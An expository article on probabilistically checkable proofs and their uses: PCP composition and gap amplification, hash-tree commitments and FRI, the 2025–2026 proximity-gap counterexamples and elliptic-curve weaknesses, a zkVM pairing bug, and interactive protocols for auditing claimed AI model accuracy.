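Adding one test turns the Hadamard construction into a PCP of proximity. Some of the unknowns stand for the bits of the artifact. The verifier reads a random bit of the artifact, recovers the value of the corresponding unknown from f by self-correction, and rejects if the two values differ. If the artifact differs from the encoded assignment in 10 per cent of its bits and f is within 1 per cent of linear, each round detects the mismatch with probability at least 8 per cent.

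### One proof inside another

The sumcheck verifier reads a number of bits that grows as a power of log n. Arora and his colleagues reduced this to a constant using *composition*, in which the verifier checks a second proof instead of doing most of the reading.

The first verifier's coin tosses determine which k bits it would read and what small test it would run on them. For each possible outcome of the tosses, the prover adds a PCP of proximity, a short proof that those k bits would pass the test. Instead of running the test, a second verifier checks the short proof for the outcome that occurred and reads only a few of the k bits.

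The second verifier detects only strings that are far from passing. The first verifier therefore has to be *robust*, meaning that when the statement is false, the bits it would read are usually far from any it would accept. Encoding the symbols of the first proof helps, because one wrong symbol then becomes many wrong bits.

A Hadamard proof about k bits is at least 2^(k²) bits long, so k has to be tiny. If k is a power of log n, the proof is longer than any power of n. One round of composition with another polynomial-based proof reduces k to a power of log log n. The Hadamard proof is then short enough to use for the last round.

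Composition makes the full proof of the PCP theorem hard to follow. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) avoids composition by encoding the symbols of one polynomial-based proof in smaller codes. The main difficulty was the low-degree test, because the polynomial for each line is too long to put in a Hadamard table.

Their solution is to write a polynomial of high degree in one variable as a polynomial of low degree in several. Suppose the original polynomial has degree below 100. The term x³⁷ is x⁷ times x³⁰, so it becomes the product of two new variables that stand for x⁷ and x³⁰. Ten variables for the units digit of the exponent and ten for the tens digit are enough for all 100 terms. A table over 20 variables is much shorter than a Hadamard table for 100 coefficients, and a verifier can still test it with a constant number of queries. The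 instructions for the verifier and for an honest prover now take about a page each, and a version of the proof has been checked by computer in Lean.

### Gap amplification

Irit Dinur found a different proof of the PCP theorem in the mid-2000s, which works directly on the constraints. The theorem is equivalent to a result about rewriting constraint systems. If some assignment satisfies every constraint in the original system, some assignment satisfies every constraint in the new one. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the new constraints, called the *gap*. Because the gap is constant, checking a few randomly chosen constraints will probably find a violated one, so an assignment to the new system can serve as the PCP.

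An unsatisfiable system of a million constraints may start with a gap of only one in a million. Dinur's method at least doubles the gap in each round, until it reaches a constant.

The method treats the unknowns as vertices of a graph and each constraint, which involves two unknowns, as an edge. It first adds edges so that the graph is well connected and every vertex has the same small number of edges. Each vertex then gets a longer symbol, which gives a value for every vertex within t steps. Each new constraint corresponds to a walk of about t steps. The verifier reads the symbols at the two ends of the walk and checks that they agree with each other and satisfy the old constraints along the way.

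If a small fraction γ of the old edges are broken, a random walk of t steps crosses about tγ of them on average. Because the graph is well connected, the broken edges are spread over many walks, and the share of broken constraints grows. The prover may write long symbols that contradict one another, but Dinur proved that the gap still grows.

The symbols are now too long. Composition with a small proof, such as a Hadamard proof, makes them short again. The added proof length is manageable because the number of bits in each symbol does not depend on n. Composition also reduces the gap by a constant factor, but a large enough t more than offsets this.

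Each round multiplies the size of the system by a constant. A gap of one in a million needs about 20 rounds. In general, the number of rounds is proportional to log n, so the final size is a power of n. To get shorter proofs, Dinur started from a polynomial-based PCP by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan whose gap is already 1 over a power of log n. This PCP needs only about log log n rounds, which multiplies the size by only a power of log n.

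### Length and soundness in 2026

For a computation of T steps, the shortest known PCPs with a constant number of queries still take T × (log T)^C bits, where C is a constant, according to *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026). The paper's own construction, based on a scheme for detecting faults in a computation, is a little longer, at T^(1+ε). Sampling one of its constraints detects a false statement with a probability of only 1 over a power of log T.

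Work since Dinur has mainly improved soundness. A verifier can always reduce its error by repeating the test, but this takes more queries, and many applications need a verifier that reads just two symbols. Andrej Bogdanov showed that Dinur's method cannot reduce the error of such a verifier below 1/2. Another method, *parallel repetition*, packs t tests into one by making each symbol t times as long. This can make the error as small as one likes, but a system of size n grows to n^t.

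*Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024) combined short proofs with small error. The proof has length n × (log n)^C, the verifier reads two symbols of it, and the error can be any constant above zero. A smaller error requires a larger C and a larger set of possible symbols. The construction rearranges the constraints on a *high-dimensional expander*, a sparse but very well-connected network, where a carefully chosen small set of combined tests works almost as well as parallel repetition. Gur and colleagues extended this to PCPs of proximity, using three queries.

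For some purposes, the error should shrink as n grows. According to *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026), the number of queries in the best construction with an error of 1 over a power of n grows as a power of log log n. The 1993 *sliding scale conjecture* is that a constant number of queries would be enough if the symbols are long enough.

Even a very simple test can be enough. The verifier can read just two symbols of the proof and, for each value of the first, accept exactly one value of the second. The *unique games conjecture* is that every problem in NP has PCPs with such a verifier and an arbitrarily small error, provided that the verifier may occasionally reject a correct proof. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in September 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it with a proof in Lean.

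These results describe how length and error change as n grows, but they leave out very large constants. In *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, Park and Fan (2026) built PCPs that reveal nothing except that the statement is true, as long as nobody reads more than a chosen number of bits. If that limit is at most T, the length is again T times a power of log T. The honest verifier makes a constant number of queries, but with the constants from Dinur's analysis, it makes at least 10¹³. That many bits is more than a terabyte, so reading any shorter conventional proof in full would be quicker.

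## What do such proofs cost in practice, and what does their security rest on?

A PCP lets the verifier read only a few bits, but the whole proof is longer than the computation it describes. Suppose a rented machine runs a program for a trillion steps and writes a PCP of 300 trillion bits. The customer could rerun the program in a few minutes, but downloading the proof would take more than three days, even over a fast connection.

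The prover could keep the proof and answer questions about it, but it could then make up each answer to suit the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this by having the prover commit to the proof before hearing the questions, so that it cannot change the symbols afterward. The verifier still receives only the symbols it asks for.

### Opening one position of a hash tree

Kilian's commitment uses a *hash function*, a program that turns any data into a short string, its hash, typically 256 bits long. The function must be *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, the best general search takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

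Suppose the proof consists of eight numbers:

10, 3, 12, 16, 4, 1, 3, 9

The prover hashes each number. It then hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get one, the *root*. Together, the hashes form a *hash tree*. The prover sends the root, which is 32 bytes long however many numbers there are.

If the verifier now asks for the sixth number, the prover sends the number 1 and three hashes from the tree: the hash of the fifth number, the hash that covers the seventh and eighth, and the hash that covers the first four. The verifier works up to the root:

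1. It hashes the number 1.
2. It hashes the result together with the hash of the fifth number.
3. It hashes that result together with the hash for the seventh and eighth.
4. It hashes the hash for the first four together with that result, and compares the outcome with the root.

A prover that answered 2 instead would start this calculation with a different hash. To arrive at the same root, it would need a collision, meaning two different inputs that give the same hash, at some step. The root therefore commits the prover to all eight numbers, although the verifier has seen only one.

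Doubling the length of the proof adds one hash to each opening. For the proof of 300 trillion bits, an opening has 49 hashes and takes about 1.6 KB, so the verifier can check a hundred positions after downloading 160 KB.

The saving weakens the guarantee. A PCP is sound whatever the prover does, but in Kilian's protocol a prover with unlimited computing power could find hash collisions and open any position to any value. Cryptographers therefore call the protocol an *argument* instead of a proof.

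### Taking the questions from a hash

Kilian's verifier has to be online to tell the prover which positions to open. In 1994 Silvio Micali removed this requirement by having the prover hash the root and use the result to choose the positions. The prover cannot plan for them, because changing any symbol of the proof changes the root and therefore the positions. It can put the root and the openings in one file that anybody can check later, called a *SNARG* (succinct non-interactive argument). If the file also shows that the prover knows the underlying evidence, it is a *SNARK*.

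The error has to be far smaller when there is no live verifier. A cheating prover gets only one attempt against a live verifier, so an error of one in a million is usually small enough. A prover working alone can keep changing symbols, computing the new root and checking whether the new positions miss the contradictions, and a million attempts take seconds. Designers therefore aim for *128 bits of security*, meaning that cheating should take about 2^128 steps, a number that halves with each bit removed.

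Micali's analysis treats the hash function's outputs as truly random, but a real hash function is a fixed program. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this difference can matter by constructing, for any hash function, a program about which a widely studied proof system accepts a false statement. The program is contrived, since it has to compute that hash function itself.

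### Interactive oracle proofs and FRI

Interaction also makes the proof shorter. A written sumcheck proof has to cover every choice the verifier might make, but if the verifier makes its choices along the way, the prover writes only one polynomial per round.

In 2016, two research groups generalized this into the *interactive oracle proof*. The prover commits to a table, the verifier replies with a random number, and the prover commits to another table that depends on that number. They repeat this exchange, and at the end the verifier queries a few places in the tables. Micali's method still works, because the prover can derive each random number by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

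These proofs usually encode the record of the computation as Reed–Solomon codewords, which a verifier working alone cannot test with few queries. The FRI protocol, published in 2018, solves this by having the prover repeatedly fold each codeword to half its length.

The eight numbers in the hash tree are the values of 3 + x + 4x² + 2x³ modulo 17 at x = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 15, 13 and 9. The prover wants to show that some polynomial of degree below 4 fits all eight. It separates the even powers from the odd ones:

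(3 + 4x²) + x(1 + 2x²)

The verifier sends a random number, say α = 5. The prover puts 5 in place of the x outside the brackets and writes y for x²:

(3 + 4y) + 5(1 + 2y) = 8 + 14y

The new polynomial has degree below 2. Its table has only four entries, because the eight points form pairs with the same square, such as 2 and 15, which is −2 modulo 17. The prover commits to the values at y = 1, 4, 16 and 13, which are 5, 13, 11 and 3.

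To check the fold, the verifier opens the entries at x = 2 and x = 15, which are 3 and 1. Half their sum is 2, the value of the first bracket. Half their difference is 1, and dividing that by x = 2 gives 9, the value of the second bracket, because 2 × 9 is 1 modulo 17. The folded entry should be 2 + 5 × 9 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17 and matches the prover's entry at y = 4.

Another fold leaves a constant, which the verifier can read in full. A table of 16 million entries takes up to 24 folds. The verifier chooses its pairs only after the last fold and follows each one through all the tables. The folded tables together are shorter than the first table, so they add little to the prover's work.

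### What the prover and the verifier pay

With 16 million entries in the first table, following one pair takes openings of about 24 hashes, then 23, and so on, for a total of about 300 hashes, or 9.6 KB. A hundred such queries come to nearly a megabyte. Designers reduce the size by folding eight or sixteen entries into one and by sending only one copy of any hash that several openings share. The verifier computes about 30,000 hashes, which takes a laptop a few hundredths of a second at most.

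The prover does much more work. Most users now want to prove that ordinary programs ran correctly, so engineers have built general-purpose provers called *zkVMs*, which record every step of a simple simulated processor and prove that it followed the program. *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (Setty, 2026) describes Microsoft's Magnetar, which supports standard programming languages.

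The best-documented costs come from Ethereum. Nodes have traditionally checked each block by rerunning all its transactions, and the Ethereum Foundation wants them to be able to check a proof instead. In July 2025, according to cryptonewz, it set a target of proving 99 per cent of blocks within 10 seconds on hardware that costs about $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Shifts Focus From Speed to Security With New 2026 Deadline* reports that by December proving times had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, costs had fallen by a factor of 45, and the target hardware could prove 99 per cent of blocks in under 10 seconds.

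At the limits of that target, one proof uses 100,000 joules, which costs less than half a cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, so hardware that lasts three years adds about 1.3 cents per block. Suppose an ordinary computer drawing 100 watts can rerun the block in half a second. That takes 50 joules, so proving the block uses 2,000 times as much energy as rerunning it. This would waste energy if only one customer needed the result, but Ethereum has thousands of nodes, and the network as a whole saves energy once more than 2,000 of them check the proof instead of rerunning the block.

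Whoever runs the prover pays first, but a rollup's operator can recover the cost from users' fees, and a cloud provider can add it to the customer's bill. Everybody who checks the proof has to download it, so the Foundation also limits its size.

Proofs of neural-network inference have a similar overhead. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang built zkLLM, which took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters and produced a proof smaller than 200 KB. Running such a model once takes about a second on similar hardware, so proving was up to a thousand times slower. If these provers have since improved as fast as Ethereum's, the slowdown is now much smaller. The proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output, which may still be false. Freivalds' test can check the matrix products with much less computation, but the verifier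 then needs the model's parameters.

### The proximity-gap conjectures

The size of a hash-based proof depends mainly on the number of queries, and until late 2025 most designers relied on an unproved conjecture to choose that number.

Suppose a cheating prover starts with a table that is δ-far from every polynomial of low enough degree. The prover can fold falsely, but about a fraction δ of the pairs will then fail the verifier's check. It can also fold honestly and hope that the result is closer to a valid codeword than the original table. Folding multiplies the table for the odd powers by the random number α and adds it to the table for the even powers. The prover benefits if two tables far from the code often have a sum close to it. A *proximity gap* guarantees that this almost never happens.

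For a code of rate ρ, mathematicians have proved such a guarantee for distances δ up to 1 − √ρ. Designers assumed that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ, the greatest distance that makes sense. At rate 1/4, the difference is large:

| Basis for the guarantee | Largest δ | Chance that one query misses | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 1/2 | 1/2 | 128 |
| Conjecture | 3/4 | 1/4 | 64 |

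Relying on the conjecture also halves the number of queries at any other rate, because the chance that a query misses falls from √ρ to ρ.

Three papers released within a week in November 2025 disproved the conjecture for some distances close to 1 − ρ. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refuted versions of it underlying FRI and three related protocols, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. In April 2026, *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gave another family of counterexamples, based on a sketch by Dmitry Krachun and Stepan Kazanin.

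A small case shows how Kambiré's construction works. Take the values of x² and x³ modulo 17 at the same eight points as before, and let the code consist of all straight lines a + bx, which gives it rate 1/4. Any table agrees with some line in at least two places. Neither x² nor x³ agrees with any line in more than two, so both are as far from the code as a table can be. Now multiply out

(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4) = x³ − 7x² + 14x − 8.

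This product is zero at x = 1, 2 and 4, so x³ − 7x² agrees with the line 8 − 14x at those three points. Any other three of the eight points give a similar product, with minus their sum as the multiplier of x². These sums cover 16 of the 17 possible multipliers. So two tables can each be at distance 6/8 from the code while their combination is at distance 5/8 for almost every α.

Real systems draw α from a far larger set, so a few bad values do no harm. But Kambiré proves that for some long codes, at distances about 1/log n below 1 − ρ, the number of bad values exceeds any chosen power of the length n.

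These results did less damage to deployed systems than to the conjecture. In *Proximity Gaps*, Mohnblatt (2025) estimates that moving to the nearest settings that had not been disproved makes proofs at most 2 to 3 per cent larger and slower to verify. A system that keeps its old settings therefore loses at most about four of its 128 bits of security. Moving to settings that are fully proven secure doubles the proof size and verification time. The prover's time hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the length of the encoded table.

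The proven guarantee, however, is much weaker, at only 64 bits for 64 queries at rate 1/4. A wealthy attacker could carry out 2^64 steps, but nobody has shown that an attack needing so few exists. Settling whether the stronger guarantee holds may be difficult, since Crites and Stewart proved that a strong enough positive answer would also answer an old open question in coding theory about how badly a codeword can be damaged while still leaving only a short list of candidates for the original.

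The Ethereum Foundation decided in December 2025 not to depend on the answer. It warned that anyone who can forge a proof can "mint tokens from nothing, rewrite state, steal funds". According to Coinlive, the Foundation told zkVM teams to reach 100 bits of provable security with proofs under 600 KB by the end of May 2026, and 128 bits with proofs under 300 KB by the end of the year. Adding queries will not be enough to meet the second target, because more queries also make the proof larger.

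Better mathematics would help, and the Ethereum Foundation is offering a prize for it. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the problems the prize covers. In August 2026 the Foundation turned one of them into a public contest for AI agents, described in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Entrants use their agents to prove a larger lower bound on the security of one particular code, with a target of 128 bits. They submit their proofs in Lean. One program checks that the theorem is the one the organisers fixed, and Lean checks the proof, so no person has to read the proof before the bound is raised. The organisers publish each accepted proof for other entrants to build on.

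### Proofs that rest on elliptic curves

Groth16, one of the smallest SNARKs, produces proofs of less than 200 bytes, about a thousandth the size of a typical hash-based proof. Groth16 and another system, PLONK with KZG commitments, use *pairings*, which are operations on the points of special elliptic curves (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026, *AI meets Cryptography 2*).

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Given a point G and a number τ, a computer can quickly compute τG, the sum of τ copies of G. Recovering τ from G and τG is the *discrete logarithm problem*. On a curve with N-bit keys, the best general method has long taken about 2^(N/2) steps.

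To set up KZG commitments, someone picks a secret τ, publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on, and deletes τ. The commitment to a polynomial f is the single point f(τ)G, which the prover can calculate from the published points. Anyone who knows τ can open any commitment to any value, so an attacker who solves one discrete logarithm to find τ can forge every proof that uses the setup. Hash-based proofs have no such secret.

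Two separate developments in late 2026 concerned this problem. The first began in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It stated that in the worst case, the time needed to decide whether a 3CNF formula with n variables has a solution grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. Within days, researchers in Bochum used the result to design a new discrete-logarithm algorithm. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, its expected running time on a curve over a b-bit prime field is

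2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))).

On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren posted a version that uses no randomness. Both algorithms are *subexponential*, meaning that for long enough keys they are faster than any method whose exponent is a fixed fraction of b.

If the constant hidden in the O(…) were 1, the new algorithm would be faster than the old attack only for keys longer than 65,536 bits. For 256-bit keys, its exponent would be about 152, compared with 128 for the old attack. 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* ("Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?"), worked through the steps of the November algorithm for P-256, a standard 256-bit curve. A single exhaustive search within it takes far more work than the old attack, so the algorithm gives no reason to lower the 128-bit security estimate.

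The refutation of the hypothesis also does little harm to the other methods. The PCP theorem never depended on it. There is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for solving 3CNF formulas, and a faster way of solving them doesn't produce hash collisions in practice. An attacker would have to write the hash function as a formula with many thousands of variables. Even with only 10,000, the algorithm would have to cut the exponent by a factor of about 80 to match the ordinary search of 2^128 steps. Theoretical results that assumed the hypothesis do lose their support, including some that combined it with short PCPs to argue that even approximating certain problems takes nearly exponential time.

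The second development is more worrying for anyone who uses these curves, but outsiders know much less about it. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld the methods and did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

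The same day, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passed on a rumour that a new attack takes 2^(N/3) steps on an N-bit curve instead of 2^(N/2). A 256-bit curve would then have 85 bits of security instead of 128. Cook's rough estimates of the energy cost of one such attack range from $10 million to $1 billion.

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned people to treat one pairing curve, BN254, as insecure, even against ordinary computers. Many SNARKs use BN254, including those in Tornado Cash, a service that uses proofs to hide the link between a deposit and its withdrawal. Someone who could forge these proofs could withdraw other people's money, so the Foundation advised depositors to take theirs out over the coming weeks. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) also lists the privacy tools RAILGUN and Privacy Pools as affected, along with bridges and rollups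 that use the curve. According to Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026), the Foundation said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe.

According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote that a nation-state may be able to break BLS12-381, the curve that validators use to sign blocks, and that it is "no longer comfortably safe". He cited unverified "whisper networks", so this is weak evidence of an attack, but he also said that Ethereum had reworked its plans towards hash-based cryptography. Ethereum's data availability sampling uses KZG commitments on the same curve. If someone recovered their secret τ, a block producer could publish columns that do not belong to any valid codeword, and sampling would no longer guarantee that nodes could rebuild the data.

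| Proof system | Curve weaknesses of late 2026 | Failure of the proximity-gap conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 or PLONK with KZG, on BN254 | Treat as insecure | Not affected |
| Groth16 or PLONK with KZG, on BLS12-381 | In doubt, on unverified reports | Not affected |
| FRI, STIR and WHIR | Not affected | May need more queries |
| Hash-based proof inside a Groth16 proof on BN254 | Treat as insecure | May need more queries |

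Storing and checking a hash-based proof of several hundred kilobytes on Ethereum is expensive, so many rollups post only a Groth16 proof that the hash-based proof is valid, as in the last row. A forger can then attack the elliptic curve that Groth16 relies on instead of the hash-based proof.

The security of hash-based systems still depends on their hash functions. Some designers replace standard hash functions with newer ones such as Poseidon, whose computations take less work to prove. Cryptographers have had less time to look for attacks on these newer functions, and the Ethereum Foundation has been paying them to do so since November 2024.

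### Faults in the code

A proof system can also fail because of a programming mistake, as happened in OpenVM, a widely used zkVM. Chaliasos and Pham describe a bug in a library that programs running on OpenVM use to check pairings. The bug let a dishonest prover make any false pairing equation pass.

A verifier in a pairing-based system usually has to check whether a product of pairings equals 1. The first stage of the calculation gives a number f, but different values of f can represent the same product. The standard remedy is to raise f to a very large power, which takes a lot of work to prove. The library used a shortcut in which the prover supplies two numbers, s and c, and the program checks that f × s equals a certain power of c.

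This is safe only if s comes from a restricted set of numbers that cannot affect the answer, but the library never checked this. A dishonest prover could set c to 1 and s to 1/f, which satisfies the equation whatever f is. The zkVM would then correctly prove that the program had run and accepted the pairing. A program that used the library to check signatures could accept forged ones, with a valid proof that it had checked them.

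Tests with honest provers would not reveal such a fault, because honest provers supply a suitable s. A stronger hash function or more queries would not help either, because the proving system itself was sound. Chaliasos and Pham's company had scanned OpenVM several times with general-purpose language models, which found nothing exploitable. The company's specialised AI auditor found the fault after more than nine hours, and its staff confirmed it. OpenVM's developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

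## What can a checker learn about a large dataset or model with a prover's help?

Hash-based proofs are secure only if the prover cannot find collisions. A verifier that can question the prover live does not need this assumption. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the full version of a 2008 method that lets weak devices check work they hand to stronger ones. One of its examples is SETI@home, which sent radio recordings to volunteers' computers to search for signs of alien life. A dishonest volunteer could skip the search and report that a recording contained nothing.

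The method treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers, from the input to the output. The prover first makes a claim about the output. The sumcheck protocol then reduces a claim about one layer to a claim about one random entry in the low-degree extension of the layer before it. Repeating this step leaves a claim about one entry in the low-degree extension of the input, and the verifier computes that entry itself.

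For a circuit with S gates in d layers, the prover's work is at most polynomial in S. The verifier's time is n, the length of the input, times a polynomial in d and log S. The method suits computations that can be split among many processors, because their circuits have many gates but few layers. The circuit also needs a short description, since the verifier has no time to read all of it.

The verifier doesn't have to do the computation, but it still has to read the whole input, because every symbol affects the last entry. If someone trustworthy has already encoded the input, which is rare for large datasets, the verifier can look the entry up instead. Goldwasser and colleagues show that its running time then depends only on d and log S.

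### Reading only part of the input

*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) removed the need to read the whole input by accepting the same compromise as property testing, which is that the verifier may accept an invalid input if it is close to a valid one. In an *interactive proof of proximity*, the verifier queries a few positions of the input and exchanges messages with a prover. It will probably accept a valid input if the prover is honest, and will probably reject an ε-far input whatever the prover does.

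*A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (Goldreich, 2026) explains why the 2008 protocol needs more than a small change. The protocol ends with a claim about one entry in the encoding of the input x. Even if the claim is false for x, it may be true for another string that differs from x in only a few places, and a checker cannot tell the two apart with a few queries.

Running many copies of the protocol at once makes it unlikely that any invalid string close to x will satisfy all the final claims. It takes about ηn log n copies to rule out every invalid string that differs from x in at most a fraction η of positions. Any string that satisfies the claims is then far from x, and a second protocol detects this with about 1/η queries.

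A smaller η means more queries but shorter messages from the prover, and the product of the two stays close to n. Balancing them gives about √n of each. For an input of a trillion bits, that is about a million queries and a million bits of messages, ignoring smaller factors. This works for every property that can be decided by a suitably regular circuit whose number of layers is at most a power of log n. It takes many rounds of messages. With only two rounds, the √n figure rises to about n^(3/4), or a billion for the same input. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, the product cannot be much smaller than n for some of these properties.

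For some tasks the prover helps much more. Rothblum and colleagues designed protocols specifically for checking which of two symbols is in the majority and whether a well-connected graph is bipartite. The savings over the best possible tester without a prover are polynomial in one case and exponential in the other.

### Checking a claimed average

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) apply the idea to claims about AI models. Suppose a model's owner claims that 90 per cent of its answers are correct. An auditor is willing to accept the claim if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of 90 per cent, but wants to reject it if the rate is more than 2 points away. The difference between these two tolerances is the *gap* g, here 0.01. Evaluating one item requires running the model and perhaps paying an expert to judge the answer.

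Without help, the auditor would need about 1/g² evaluations, as in a polling audit. The simplest protocol moves most of this work to the owner:

1. The auditor draws about 1/g² random items and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner evaluates them all and sends back every result.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of these results is too far from the claim.
4. The auditor evaluates about 1/g of the items, chosen at random, and rejects if any result differs from the owner's.

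With g = 0.01, the owner evaluates about 10,000 items and the auditor about 100, up to constants.

The auditor needs to recheck only a few answers because one false result hardly changes an average. Suppose only 87 per cent of the model's answers are correct, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 8,700 correct ones. To report 90 per cent, the owner has to mark about 300 wrong answers as correct. If the auditor rechecks 100 answers at random, there is a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 300.

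The constants are fairly large. The sample's average may differ from the true rate, so step 3 has to allow for some error, and this lets a dishonest owner support a false claim with fewer false results. With the bounds that Couteau and colleagues use, the sample needs about 295,000 items to limit the risk from an unlucky sample to 5 per cent. The owner could then succeed by falsifying only a quarter of 1 per cent of the results, so the auditor needs about 1,200 rechecks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. The owner still has to do about 250 times as many evaluations as the auditor.

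As in other spot checks, the order of the steps matters. The owner must commit to the model before the auditor draws the items, and must send all the results before learning which ones the auditor will recheck.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with far fewer than 1/g² evaluations in total, or with far fewer than 1/g by the auditor. If the total could be much smaller, an auditor could play both parts alone and estimate the rate from fewer samples than estimation requires, which is impossible. If the auditor made far fewer than 1/g evaluations, the owner of a slightly worse model could answer as if it were the better one, and the auditor would probably never evaluate an item on which the two models differ.

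An honest owner also faces a small risk of rejection, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Removing this risk would require the two parties to evaluate a fixed fraction of all possible items.

### Real and generated test items

If the test items come from real life, such as conversations with customers, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, even though it evaluates only about 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that a prover cannot reduce this number unless the claimed rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. A dishonest owner can answer as if the customers were a different group, for whom the model works better. The auditor can detect this only from its own sample, and it needs about 1/g² items to tell apart two rates that differ by about g. The protocol therefore saves money when items are cheap to collect but expensive to evaluate.

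If a public program can generate test items from random seeds, the owner and the auditor can produce the same test set from one short seed, and the auditor needs to generate only the items it rechecks. The seed can come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model and everyone has agreed on the generator and the rules for judging answers. The owner then evaluates the model on one public test set, which any number of auditors can use, each secretly choosing which items to recheck. Covering 100 criteria instead of one enlarges the set only from about 295,000 items to 664,000, though each answer may need to be judged separately for some criteria.

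The result then applies only to generated items. Let τ be the largest difference between any event's probability under the generator and its probability in real life. A rate measured on generated items can differ from the rate for real items by as much as τ, and the protocol does not measure τ.

Rates for small groups can be much further off. If τ is 1 per cent and a group makes up 5 per cent of the generated items, Couteau and colleagues bound the error in that group's rate at 50 percentage points. Generators also tend to represent small groups poorly.

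### When the two parties judge differently

Step 4 assumes that the owner and the auditor get the same result for the same item. If people judge the answers, an honest owner could fail because of a single difference of opinion. The auditor therefore has to count the mismatches and reject only if there are too many.

Suppose each judgment is yes or no, and the two parties' judges disagree on a fraction κ of items. This disagreement can make an honest claim look wrong by an extra κ and a false claim look closer to the truth by κ, so the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. If g is 1 per cent and κ is 0.2 per cent, the usable gap is 0.6 per cent. Up to constants, the owner's work then rises from about 10,000 evaluations to 28,000, and the auditor's from 100 to 280.

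At κ = 0.5 per cent the usable gap is zero, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works with any more disagreement, however many evaluations the parties make. If the judges disagree on 5 per cent of answers, the gap has to be more than 10 percentage points. Clearer instructions for the judges might remove this limit. The auditor also confirms the average according to the owner's judges, which may differ from the average according to the auditor's own judges.

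### Comparing a model with the best alternative

An audit can confirm that a model is wrong 15 per cent of the time, but that error rate may be excellent for a hard task or poor for an easy one. A client who pays a company to train a model may want to know whether a better model was possible.

A SNARK can show that the company ran the agreed training program, but not that the resulting model is good. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that the data may have been skewed, and that even correct training on good data can produce a poor model. They proposed *PAC verification*, named after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning, in which the prover has to show that a model's error rate is within ε of the lowest rate that any model in a given class can achieve.

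The client can estimate the model's error rate from a small sample. Estimating the best possible rate is harder, because the class may contain a huge number of models. A prover can help by showing that every model in the class must make many errors.

Suppose a clinic wants a rule that flags every patient whose test score is at or above some cut-off. The prover names a score s and claims that 14 per cent of patients are ill but score below s, while another 14 per cent are healthy but score s or above. A cut-off of s or higher misses the first group, and a lower one wrongly flags the second. Every cut-off is wrong for at least 14 per cent of patients, so a rule with 15 per cent errors is within 1 percentage point of the best. To check the prover's claim, the clinic only has to estimate the two rates from a random sample.

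Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to rules with many cut-offs. The verifier then needs roughly the square root of the number of samples it would need to estimate the best possible error rate on its own. For another class of rules, a learner has to ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses, but the verifier needs only random labelled examples. The verifier leaves the choosing and asking to the prover, and arranges the questions so that it can check some of the answers against examples it already has.

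A prover's help does not always greatly reduce the number of samples a checker needs, however. For a third class, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that verifying a model takes about as many samples as learning it from scratch.

### Claims about a whole distribution

A buyer of data may care about more than an average, such as the number of different customers in a stream of transactions. Chiesa and Gur began the study of proofs for such claims in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (2017). The verifier draws random records from an unknown distribution over N possible values. It also questions a prover who knows more about the distribution.

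For several properties of a distribution over N possible values, including how many of the values occur, a checker without a prover needs about N/log N samples. With a prover, about √N are enough (Herman and Rothblum, 2025, *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*). For a million possible values, this reduces the sample from about 72,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) extends efficient verification to a much wider range of properties, provided that the prover cannot find hash collisions.

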